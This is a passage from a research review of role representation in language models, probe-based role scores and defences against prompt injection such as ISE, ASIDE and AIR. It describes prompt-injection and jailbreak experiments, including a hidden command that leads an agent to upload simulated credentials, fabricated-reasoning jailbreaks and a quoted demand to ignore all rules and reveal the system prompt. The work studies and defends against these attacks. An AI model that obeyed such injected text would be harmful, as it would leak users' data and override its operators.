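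Existing transcripts wouldn't isolate it either, because what people say helps identify them. *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints* (2025) trained a text classifier to identify characters from the television series *Friends*. It was 27% accurate on single lines and over 70% with the five preceding turns. In *Voices as Handles* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra estimated the number of people in 120 transcripts without speaker labels. It was exactly right for about 34% of the transcripts and within one for 72%.

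The missing test would attribute the same sentence to different speakers under one role tag. For example, one version of a tool result could contain an email from Alice to Bob that says "Please move the review to Thursday", and another could swap the names in the header. Both versions contain the same words, so a probe that predicts the sender has to use the attribution. The recipient's name should come before the sender's in half the emails, or the probe could rely on the order of the names. With four people who each send every sentence equally often, guessing would be 25% accurate.

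This test could fail even if the model is keeping track of the speakers. The emotion and trait results suggest that the model may have a direction for "the person now speaking" but no fixed direction for Alice. A second probe should therefore predict whether a message has the same sender as the previous one, in threads where people sometimes write twice in a row.

Researchers could then put the same threads in user tags and in tool tags. If a probe trained on one version worked on the other, the speaker signal would not depend on the role. They could also make Alice the chat's user and apply an ordinary role probe to her emails. If her sentences had higher Userness than the same sentences from Bob, the role score would depend on the speaker, even though both emails are tool text.

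## Models built to mark the role of every token

In the chat models that Ye and colleagues probed, a few tag tokens give the role of a whole message, and attention has to carry that information to the other tokens. Several research groups have instead modified the model so that every token's vector carries a mark of its role. The application sets the mark according to whether the text came from the developer, the user or a web page, so an attacker can't change it by typing a fake tag. These models help test whether making the role more readable leads a model to follow the right instructions.

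### One added vector per role

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector to each token's starting vector. Their design, ISE, has one such vector for each of four roles: system, user, data and output. If the token at position $m$ is $x_m$ and its role is $h_m$, the model receives

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, this adds only 16,384 parameters, which the model learns during ordinary fine-tuning.

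Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on data without any attacks, then tested it with commands hidden in the text it had to process. With special tokens around each part of the prompt, the model resisted 50.6% of the attacks. Adding ISE's role vectors raised this to 66.4%. About half of the gain came from one attack, which inserts a fake reply to the user's request and then a new command. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares its replies with reference replies, barely changed (72.7% to 72.1%). When the training data included attacks, ISE raised resistance to unfamiliar attacks from 82.9% to 90.3%.

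A model can resist attacks without respecting roles. In tests of whether an attacker could extract the system prompt, the most resistant ISE model followed instructions relatively poorly. Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes revealed only part of the prompt, which didn't count as a successful attack.

The gains from ISE have also been hard to reproduce. Zverev and colleagues started from the same Llama-2-13B and used the same four kinds of attack, but in their test ISE raised average resistance only from 54.7% to 55.8%. Their prompts and training data differed somewhat from the original ones, and it isn't clear which difference matters. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ISE design to five levels of authority.

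### Rotating the data

ASIDE, the design by Zverev and colleagues, distinguishes only instructions from data. Instruction tokens keep their usual starting vectors. For data tokens, ASIDE splits the vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle $\theta$:

$$R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

The standard rotation is 90°, which turns $(v_1, v_2)$ into $(-v_2, v_1)$. For example, a word with the two-dimensional vector (3, 1) keeps that vector in an instruction, but in data it becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length and is perpendicular to the original. A second word, (2, 2), becomes (−2, 2). The dot product of the two vectors is 8 before and after the rotation, so words in the data keep their relations to one another. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters.

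A linear probe can't always read the role from a rotation. If the only word vectors were (3, 1) and (−3, −1), their data versions would be (−1, 3) and (1, −3), and no straight line could separate the two pairs, because both are centred on zero. A probe can separate the roles if the word vectors share some component. With (3, 1) and (2, 2), for example, the first number is positive in instructions and negative in data. A probe could also learn common words one by one, since each word has only two possible vectors before the first layer. Perfect accuracy there therefore mostly confirms that the designers added the mark, and accuracy in later layers is more informative.

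The model might also learn to undo the rotation. Zverev and colleagues checked this by comparing activations for the last token of the prompt in ASIDE and in an ordinary model. The cosine similarity between the two activations, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was near 0 at the start. It rose to 0.8 at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B and ended around 0.7. The ISE model's activations were closer to the ordinary model's, with a similarity above 0.9 at layer 9.

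### Probe accuracy next to behaviour

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of each of six pretrained models: an ordinary version with special tokens around instructions and data, an ISE version and an ASIDE version. The training data contained about 52,000 ordinary tasks and no attacks. They tested the models by planting an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. Utility is the share of planted instructions that a model follows when they appear in the instruction part. The separation score is the share of those followed instructions that the model ignores when they appear in the data part.

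The table gives results for four of the models, in percent. The last column is the success rate of attacks hidden in emails, web pages, tables and texts to be summarised.

| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, ISE | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, ordinary → ASIDE | Attack success, ordinary → ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 → 39.1 | 19.0 → 4.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 → 61.9 | 15.8 → 3.0 |
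| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 → 72.6 | 18.3 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 → 66.3 | 10.2 → 2.8 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for the main probe experiments, probe accuracy fell to about the ordinary model's level in ISE but stayed higher in ASIDE. ASIDE also behaved better on most measures. Its separation score was 83.1%, compared with 65.9% for ISE, and the success rate of attacks hidden in documents fell from 13.6% in the ordinary model to 4.1%. But utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0%, and attack success rose from 66.0% to 78.4% on RuLES, a set of scenarios in which a user tries to make the model break a simple rule.

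The benefit also varied among the six models. On one set of attacks, which puts commands at both the beginning and the end of the data, ASIDE lowered the average success rate from 45% to 36%. Nearly all of that improvement came from Qwen3 and Mistral 7B. For the other four models, the average was about 50% with or without the rotation.

Mistral had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 points, but its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. A model can raise its separation score just by following fewer planted instructions. A model that ignored roles and followed half of them at random would score 50%, and one that followed a quarter at random would score 75%. By this reasoning, about 20 of Mistral's 44 points could come from lower compliance. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop in utility to a brittle test, noting that Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose slightly. Utility held steady or rose in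 the four models in the table, so lower compliance doesn't explain their gains.

In ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues' probe for instruction-like text responded to 5% of data tokens and 15% of tokens in planted instructions, less than half the rates in the ordinary model. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers trained a separate probe for ASIDE, using rotated examples of non-instructions and unrotated examples of instructions. The probe could therefore have learned to detect the rotation, which would lower its readings on data even if the model still represented the planted text as an instruction.

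### A signal at every layer

To keep the role signal from weakening with depth, Kariyappa and Suh add it again at every layer. Their design, AIR (augmented intermediate representations), has a separate table of learned vectors $S_j$ for each layer $j$. If token $i$ has privilege level $k_i$, its activation $x_{ij}$ becomes

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

before the layer processes it. The model adds one more vector after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B with three levels, the tables contain about 400,000 numbers, or 0.005% of the model's parameters. The levels are instructions, data and the model's own response. System and user instructions share a level, so the experiments don't test whether AIR helps a model put the system message above the user's.

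The researchers trained three models to resist attacks, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates correct replies, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to prefer correct replies to incorrect ones. Handwritten attacks almost never worked on any of the trained models. The models differed much more under an automated attack that had full access to their weights. The table gives this attack's success rate in percent.

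| Model and training | Special tokens | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

AIR did best in every row. Its advantage over the next best design ranged from a factor of 1.4 to about 9, and the low end is slightly below the minimum of 1.6 that Kariyappa and Suh report. The training method mattered about as much as the design. With special tokens alone, switching from SFT to DPO cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 77% to 13%. Every attack in this test was meant to make the model print "hacked!".

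The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Where the signal enters | Does role become less readable with depth? | Models trained | Cost in ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISE | Added at the input | Yes, to about the ordinary level | Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Little on AlpacaEval; slightly more refusals of harmless requests with two of three training sets |
| ASIDE | Rotation at the input | Less than in ISE | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B | Utility down 7 points on Llama 3.1 and 20 on Mistral |
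| AIR | Added at every layer | Not measured | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval down 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, little change elsewhere |

Other designs make the change depend on the token. DRIP edits instruction-like tokens in the data so that they no longer act as commands but keep their information. For example, the model should still be able to use "Preheat the oven" as a step in a recipe. ISE turns a data token's vector $e$ into $e + s$ and ASIDE turns it into $Re$, while DRIP computes $f(e)$ with a learned function $f$. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) also takes context into account, and reports better resistance to standard attacks and to a new one aimed at models that use tools.

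*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) describes a more recent design that also changes attention. It labels each token as operator instructions, the assistant's own text, user input or external content. As in ISE, the model adds a learned vector for the label, but it multiplies this label vector by a learned scale $\alpha$ because transformers repeatedly rescale their activations. If a token's vector doubles in length while the label vector stays the same, rescaling leaves the label vector at about half its former size. Kariyappa and Suh had a related problem with Qwen, whose activations are unusually large, and had to initialize its role vectors five times larger.

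Zhang and colleagues then add a learned number $b$ to the score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b(r_i, r_j)$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two tokens' labels, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The number is strongly negative when the assistant's text attends to external content and close to zero for permitted pairs. If two tokens would otherwise get equal attention, a value of −3 for one of them cuts its share from 50% to about 5%. In the researchers' own tests, attack success was near zero on four datasets, and the model withstood attacks optimised against it with full access to its weights. It followed general instructions about as well as the original model. Summarising a long web page would be a harder test of how much the design reduces the model's usefulness, because the answer has to come from external content.

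Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited protection against attacks that adapt to the defence, and Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on fixed benchmarks.

### Whether readable roles explain the gains

The three versions in the ASIDE experiments had the same training data, so the differences between them probably come from the design. But the rotation could have made role more readable and improved behaviour without the first effect causing the second. For example, a pretrained model has never processed rotated embeddings, so it may be less likely to follow a rotated command even if no later layer uses the role.

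The contrast between ISE and ASIDE is some evidence that readability matters. Both make role perfectly readable at the input, but only ASIDE keeps it well above the ordinary model's level in later layers, and only ASIDE consistently improves separation. Qwen3 fits this pattern less well. ISE lowered its separation score by 10.6 points, yet attacks succeeded less often than on the ordinary model in seven of eight benchmarks, and ISE did better than ASIDE on three of them. Separation and resistance to attacks are evidently different, and a single measure of how readable role is can't explain both.

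Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3, and separation was highest at 90°. If the distance between the instruction and data versions of a word were what mattered, 180° should have worked best, because it moves the vector farther. For example, rotating (3, 1) by 180° gives (−3, −1), which is 6.3 from the original, while rotating it by 90° gives a point 4.5 away. The researchers report no probe results for the other angles, so role may still have been most readable in later layers at 90°.

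There are no probe results for AIR. It adds a learned vector to the activations at every layer, which is the same operation as steering. The vectors may therefore directly suppress the model's tendency to follow commands in data instead of encoding where the text came from.

The strongest evidence that the mark itself affects behaviour comes from an intervention on the trained ASIDE models. Zverev and colleagues took instructions planted in the data and replaced their rotated vectors with the unrotated ones used for instruction tokens, leaving everything else the same. The models then followed the planted instructions almost twice as often. Retraining can't explain this difference, because each model had the same weights in both conditions. But the swap changes everything the later layers compute from those tokens, so it doesn't show that the models use the direction a probe reads. Showing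 this would require changing only that direction at a later layer.

Even a perfectly readable role wouldn't guarantee correct behaviour. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model can fully prevent prompt injection if trusted and untrusted text go through the same computation. One step of their argument concerns how well any classifier could tell the two apart. When both are equally common, the lowest possible error is

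$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions of activations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the best classifier is still wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues prove that TV is below 1 at the input because a word has the same vector in both kinds of text, but this isn't true of ISE or ASIDE. For later layers, they assume that the distributions overlap.

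Another step in their argument does apply to both designs. Untrusted text still contributes to the attention sums from which the model computes its refusals and tool calls, and nothing forces the model to use the mark. The attention bias used by Zhang and colleagues directly reduces this contribution but does not eliminate it, because the penalty is finite.

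## Whether role scores predict which instruction is followed

The redesigned models in the previous section made roles easier to read, and some of them also resisted more attacks. For ordinary chat models, one question is whether models with more accurate role probes follow their system prompts more often. A separate question is whether, within one model, the role score on a particular prompt predicts which instruction the model will follow.

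Role scores could predict when a given model follows the system message without predicting which models follow it more often. Suppose model A separates roles almost perfectly but follows the system message in only 40% of conflicts because it had little training on them. Model B separates roles less cleanly but follows the system message in 90% of conflicts. The model with clearer roles has worse adherence, but within each model, the failures could still be mostly prompts whose system text has low Systemness. The direct evidence so far concerns only prediction within a model.

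### Comparing models

No one appears to have published a comparison of role-probe accuracy with system-prompt adherence across models. Ye and colleagues trained role probes on four models but tested prediction only on gpt-oss-20b. The two gpt-oss models allow a crude comparison. The larger one did better in OpenAI's test of keeping a forbidden phrase secret. When Ye and colleagues put conversations inside tool tags, the larger model's Toolness was slightly higher than the smaller model's for user text but lower for replies. These results don't suggest a pattern, and two models would be too few to establish one.

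Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, ran a larger study, but their probes predicted the category of a system prompt rather than the role of a message. They gave 20 system prompts, in five categories such as personas, safety rules and output formats, to 17 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. In 14 of the models, they trained linear probes to predict the category from the change that the prompt made to the activations. The probes were 97.8% accurate on average and at least 85% accurate at every layer. Because accuracy was close to its ceiling in every model, it can't explain much of the difference in how the models behave. The task may also have been easy, since 19 prompts supplied all 1,900 examples and the probes could have succeeded by recognising individual prompts.

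Usama and Chang also measured the share of layers at which a system prompt substantially changed the pattern of activations. This share varied much more between models, from 3.6% to 68.8%. Models with a higher share tended to give more varied replies under the different system prompts (a rank correlation of 0.761). But no user message contradicted the system prompt in these experiments, so varied replies are not evidence of adherence. Six of the 17 models are different sizes of Qwen2.5, and all six have low shares, so the correlation partly reflects differences between model families.

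Balp-Straffon and colleagues' outcome probes, which predict the model's choice instead of a token's role, were slightly more accurate on the models that respected the hierarchy less. The comparison covers three models, so this order would occur by chance one time in six.

A proper comparison would require training the same kind of role probe on perhaps 20 open models and testing them all on the same conflicting instructions. Even then, a correlation could arise because larger or better-trained models do well on both measures. Comparing checkpoints from one model's training on the instruction hierarchy would be more informative. If adherence rose from 50% to 90% while probe accuracy stayed the same, the training would have changed how the model handles conflicts without making roles easier for the probe to detect.

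### 160 conflicts between system and user

Ye and colleagues report the most direct test within a model in an appendix to the latest version of their paper. They built 160 prompts from a set that Geng and colleagues wrote to study failures of the instruction hierarchy. Each prompt has one instruction in the system message and an incompatible one in the user message. In a typical conflict from that set, which Zeng also used, the system message requires at least ten sentences and the user message requires fewer than five.

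Ye and colleagues recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations before it began its reply and calculated the ratio of Systemness to Userness. They fitted a logistic regression that used this ratio to predict whether the user's instruction would override the system's. They also fitted the same kind of regression to two simple baselines and repeated the procedure with shuffled labels.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
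| Ratio of Systemness to Userness | 0.74 |
| Average size of the activations | 0.60 |
| Number of tokens | 0.59 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.52 |

An AUROC of 0.74 is modest, and Zeng's outcome probes on Llama-3.1-8B exceeded 0.89. But those probes were trained on thousands of examples of the model's choices, while the role probe was trained only on neutral web text in different tags. The regression used outcomes, but with a single predictor it can only set the direction and scale of the scores, so it has little room to overfit.

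Ye and colleagues' theory implies that overrides should be more common when Systemness is low relative to Userness. The AUROC of 0.74 doesn't show whether the relationship runs in that direction, because a fitted regression would have the same AUROC if the relationship were reversed, and they don't report the coefficient.

They also give no confidence intervals. If the user won half of the conflicts, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.82 for the score of 0.74, and about 0.51 to 0.69 for the score of 0.60. A less even split would usually widen these intervals. The ratio is therefore probably better than the baselines, but its advantage could be much smaller than 14 points.

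Token count is a useful baseline because Systemness falls with position, so a long prompt could have a low ratio for that reason alone. But the kind of instruction in conflict is a more important baseline, and it is missing. Models are more likely to follow some instructions than others, such as requests for longer replies, regardless of role. Balp-Straffon and colleagues built a baseline from the type and phrasing of each conflict, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on gpt-oss-20b. A predictor could therefore reach a level similar to the role ratio's by detecting what the instructions are about, although the two figures don't show that the ratio is worse, since they come from different data and measures. Comparing conflicts of the same type, with each instruction appearing equally often in the system and user messages, would test whether the ratio improves prediction.

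### Success across role scores in two attack experiments

In their agent experiment on prompt injection, Ye and colleagues tested the same hidden command in 212 framings on Wikipedia pages. They ran 1,000 trials, each with a randomly drawn framing and one of ten pages, and recorded whether the agent uploaded a file of simulated credentials. They then grouped the trials by the command's Userness. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, with a nearly steady rise between them.

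The evidence is weaker than the number of trials makes it look. Every trial uses the same command, and each framing appears in about five trials on average, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of 212 framings than to 1,000 independent tests. It also tests that command on only one kind of task and one model.

The other experiment used 626 jailbreak attempts on gpt-oss-20b. Each of 313 harmful requests was used twice, once with fabricated reasoning in the model's own style and once with the same argument in plainer language. The success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

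Much of this rise comes from the contrast between the two versions. Plain-text attempts mostly have low CoTness and mostly fail, so any measure that distinguished the versions would produce a rising curve. The size of the remaining effect depends on how often the stylised version succeeded. For gpt-oss-20b, the paper reports more than 80% in the main comparison of models but 61% in a later table on style. Sorting the attempts by version alone would produce nearly the whole curve if the rate was above 80%, but not if it was 61%, because a random group of stylised attempts would then succeed well below the 90% rate of the highest group.

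Mogford tested 16 harmful prompts and found that CoTness lost its predictive power once style was held fixed.

Ye and colleagues also tested versions between the two extremes, changing one feature of the fabricated reasoning at a time. The CoTness figures for most of these edits appeared earlier, and the table adds the success rates.

| Change to the fabricated reasoning | CoTness | Attack success |
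|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace first-person pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| Replace "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Write ordinary full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Rewrite completely | 20% | 10% |

As CoTness falls, success falls almost in proportion. A straight line between the first and last rows gives 29% success for text in full sentences, close to the actual 26%. The score therefore tracks the degree of imitation as well as separating imitation from plain text. These figures are averages over differently written prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the score predicts which of two equally stylised attempts will work.

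### A worked regression

The framings of the hidden command differ in the role they name as well as in Userness. Perhaps a framing that names the user is simply more persuasive, and Userness only reflects this. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that includes both:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the attack succeeds and $U$ is the command's Userness, from 0 to 1. $D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the framing names the user and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{tool}}$ does the same for tools. Both are 0 in the baseline category, where the framing names the assistant.

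For a baseline framing with a Userness of 0.2, the right-hand side is −2.16 + 1.20 = −0.96, which converts to a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.96})$, or about 28%. With a Userness of 0.8, the right-hand side is 2.65 and the probability is about 93%. The table shows the same calculation for all three categories.

| Userness | Names the assistant | Names the user | Names a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% | 47% | 17% |
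| 0.5 | 70% | 84% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 97% | 88% |

Userness matters more than the named role in this model. Naming the user instead of the assistant has the same effect as raising Userness by 0.14 (0.84/6.01). Ye and colleagues also report that, among framings that name the user, those with higher Userness succeeded more often.

The relationship is clearly positive, but its steepness is uncertain. The coefficient of 6.01 has a standard error of 1.30, adjusted for dependence between trials with the same framing, and its 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 8.6. If we keep the starting success rate at 28%, raising Userness to 0.8 would lift it to between 75% and 98%.

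The predictions for a Userness of 0.8 may also lie outside most of the data. The framings in the top 5% by Userness all name the user, and commands in this group succeeded 70% of the time. For framings that name the user, the formula predicts 70% success at a Userness of 0.36 and about 97% at 0.8. Either few commands in the group reached 0.8, or success levels off below the formula's prediction.

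The regression also doesn't control for other differences between framings. Its only variables besides Userness are the named roles, so it treats a framing that imitates chat markup the same as one that states the role in a sentence if both name the user. Imitating the markup might raise Userness and separately make the command look like a new request that follows the end of the web page. The regression would attribute both effects to Userness.

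### Signals of presence and signals of influence

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* tests a role score and four other internal signals on two more models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The paper uses 2,000 attacks per model, each hidden in a document that the user asks the model to process, for example by summarising it. An attack counts as successful if another language model judges that the reply substantially follows the hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. The researchers measured how well each signal separated successful attacks, and separately unsuccessful ones, from 1,000 harmless documents.

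The documents are inside the user message, so Userness would be of little help. The role score is instead the average Systemness of up to 16 tokens from the document. The other signals work as follows:

- Attention Tracker measures how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to the document instead of to the user's task. It uses only attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry out attention) that shift towards an injected command in a set of simple examples.
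- The exposure probe and PIShield are the two linear probes for signs of an attack from the comparison of layers. The first predicts whether the latest tool result contained an injection, and the second whether the prompt does.
- J-Lens translates activations into words the model might be about to use and looks for ones such as "injection" and "fraud". It also reads the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it isn't purely a prediction.

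Attention Tracker scores a head by dividing its attention to the document by its combined attention to the document and the user's task. For example, a head that gives 0.06 of its attention to the document and 0.02 to the task scores 0.75. Attention Tracker averages these scores over 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma.

The table gives the AUROC for successful attacks, then for unsuccessful ones.

| Signal | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
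|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949, 0.691 | 0.887, 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873, 0.812 | 0.855, 0.615 |
| Role score (Systemness) | 0.822, 0.631 | 0.802, 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753, 0.850 | 0.519, 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637, 0.898 | 0.821, 0.980 |

On both models, the first three signals separate successful attacks from harmless text better than they separate failed attacks from it, while the last two separate failed attacks better. The researchers explain this as a difference between recognising an attack and being influenced by it. One failed attack on Qwen was a blatant demand, in the middle of some meeting notes, to ignore all rules and reveal the hidden system prompt. Such an attack is easy for a probe to detect and for the model to recognise and refuse. A successful attack in the same collection was written as an internal note in a support ticket, asking for administrators'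 access details instead of a summary. Text like this may contain fewer signs of an attack but have more effect on the reply.

On this account, PIShield and J-Lens measure whether an attack is present, while Attention Tracker measures its influence, because a model has to draw on the hidden command to obey it. High Systemness would also be a sign of influence if it meant the model was treating part of a document as a system instruction. The exposure probe doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it was trained only to detect whether an attack was present, yet it gives higher scores to attacks that succeed. The researchers note that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also explain those higher scores.

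#### Comparing successes with failures

A signal that predicts which attacks will work must separate successful attacks from failed ones, but the study compares each group only with harmless text. We can roughly estimate this separation by assuming that each signal's scores follow bell curves with the same spread in all three groups. The role score would then rank a successful attack above a failed one about 72% of the time on Qwen but only 56% on Gemma. Attention Tracker would do so about 87% of the time on Qwen and 81% on Gemma. If these estimates are roughly right, the role score is somewhat useful for predicting success on Qwen but has very little value on Gemma.

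Under the same assumption, we estimate that with a threshold that flags 5% of harmless documents on Qwen, the role score would catch about 37% of successful attacks and Attention Tracker about 75%.

The way the researchers sampled the role score may have put it at a disadvantage. The 16 tokens come from anywhere in the document, including the ordinary text around the command. If a 40-token command is in a 400-token document, fewer than two of the sampled tokens would typically belong to the command. Ye and colleagues averaged Userness over the command alone, which a defender couldn't do without already knowing where the command was. The researchers describe their role score as an exploratory adaptation, so its poor result is weak evidence against role scores in general.

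The researchers replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked, but this is unlikely to explain the role score's advantage on successful attacks. The stronger versions added a passage presenting the command as authoritative, which might raise Systemness by itself. However, they make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and only 7% on Qwen, where the role score's advantage is much larger (0.190, against 0.046 on Gemma).

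*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, a study of another defence called BASIS, did compare successful attacks directly with failed ones. A probe for whether an injection was present had an AUROC of 1.000 across six models. Applied to attacks alone, the same score predicted which would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707, while a probe trained on success reached 0.953. A probe can therefore be almost perfect at detecting attacks but mediocre at predicting their effects. The study didn't test role scores, but it supports this distinction on more models and with the more relevant comparison.

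### Contrasts between prompt types

A score can predict well across a mixed set of prompts by distinguishing kinds of prompt that have different success rates. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured a similar problem in exposure probes. They studied six open models working as agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In the usual evaluation, a probe has to separate moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in attacked conversations. The two kinds of moment also differ in position and length.

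A classifier that used only position and text lengths, with no access to the model, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 in this evaluation. When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in applications it had trained on, so it did detect something about the injections, but less than it first appeared to. At its default threshold, the probe also flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. Adding clean twins and harmless text in the same format as the attacks to the training data reduced this to 17%.

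Ye and colleagues avoid this fault when training role probes by using identical text at identical positions. It can still arise when researchers use the scores to predict behaviour. In the jailbreak attempts, the high and low scores come largely from two styles of writing. In the 160 conflicts, they may come from different kinds of instruction, and in the five-signal comparison, the attacks differ from the harmless documents in content. The agent experiment is the best controlled of these because the command is always the same, although the text around it varies.

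A text-only classifier like Kale and Vishwanath's would be another useful baseline. Theirs counts words in the latest tool result, and with the improved training data it separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as their probe. No one has reported whether the words of the 212 framings alone predict an agent's behaviour as well as Userness does. If they do, the probe adds little as a predictor, though the model may still have an internal role signal.

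The agent experiment could also provide a stricter test by comparing trials that use the same framing, since a command's Userness varies with the web page around it. Researchers could give each framing its own baseline success rate in the regression and test whether the agent obeys more often on pages where the command's Userness is higher. The published regression accounts for repeated framings only in the standard error, which changes the uncertainty but not the comparison. With about five trials per framing, the existing data are probably too sparse for this test. Running 20 framings 200 times each, over many more than ten pages, would take 4,000 trials and show whether Userness predicts anything beyond which framings tend to work.

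## Conflicts the model registers but resolves the wrong way

A model can follow the wrong instruction even if it hasn't misidentified the sender. In several studies, a model's activations or written reasoning contain information about a conflict between instructions, yet the model follows the lower-ranking one.

### Where obedience can break down

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide obedience into three stages. The model must identify the relevant instructions, resolve any conflict between them, and produce a reply that follows the result. If $I$ is the set of instructions in the context and $\ell_i$ is the rank of the source of instruction $i$, the instructions that remain in force are

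$$A = I \setminus \{\, i : \text{some } j \in I \text{ conflicts with } i \text{ and } \ell_j > \ell_i \,\}$$

Whether a piece of text acts as an instruction can depend on the user's request as well as the text's role tag. Suppose the system message forbids sharing project details outside the company, and a fetched email contains a question about a release date. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the model only needs to report the question, but if the user wants the model to answer them, the question implies an instruction that conflicts with the system message.

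To find out which stage fails, Kariyappa and Suh took conflicts between a system message and a user message from an existing benchmark and inserted 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between the two messages. At each length, they tested 541 conflicts over the form of the reply, such as word counts, and 1,860 over protected text, such as a secret code. A program checked the replies for violations. For each violation, a language model read the reasoning the tested model had written before replying and identified the earliest stage that went wrong.

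Violations generally became more common as the messages moved apart, but the cause varied. In conflicts over form, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved the conflict wrongly when nothing separated the messages, and overlooked instructions more often when the messages were far apart. In conflicts over protected text, it mainly chose the wrong resolution, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reasoned correctly and then broke the rule in its reply. The shift towards overlooked instructions may be partly an artefact of scoring, because the paper defines an unnoticed conflict as a resolution failure but scores it as an identification failure.

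In a simpler test, Gemma-4-31B had a system message instructing it to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked for a rewrite in French. Gemma stayed in English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Yet when the researchers asked it whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it was almost always right at every conversation length. This shows that Gemma could still identify the conflict when prompted to look for it, but not that it had done so before replying.

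### Eight models and 41 conflicts

Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for information about the conflict in the activations. Their outcome probes come from a benchmark of 41 pairs of opposed instructions that a program can check, such as JSON against plain English, past tense against present, or "Hello" against "Greetings" as the opening word. They combined each pair with 50 tasks, put each instruction in each position, and tested four conditions:

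- A: one instruction in the system message, with only the task in the user message
- B: one instruction in the user message, with no system message
- C: opposed instructions in the system and user messages
- D: both instructions in a single user message

Condition C also uses five styles of wording for each message, including one in which the user says to ignore all previous instructions. The total is 114,800 prompts per model.

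All eight models followed a lone instruction at least 94% of the time, so the instructions are easy to follow. In direct conflicts, system-prompt adherence ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. To isolate the effect of the system role, the researchers took adherence under plain wording and subtracted how often the model followed the first instruction in condition D, which put both instructions in one user message. They call the difference the System Authority Delta. A model with rates of 10% and 39% has a delta of −0.29.

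| Model | System Authority Delta | Replies that comment on the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |
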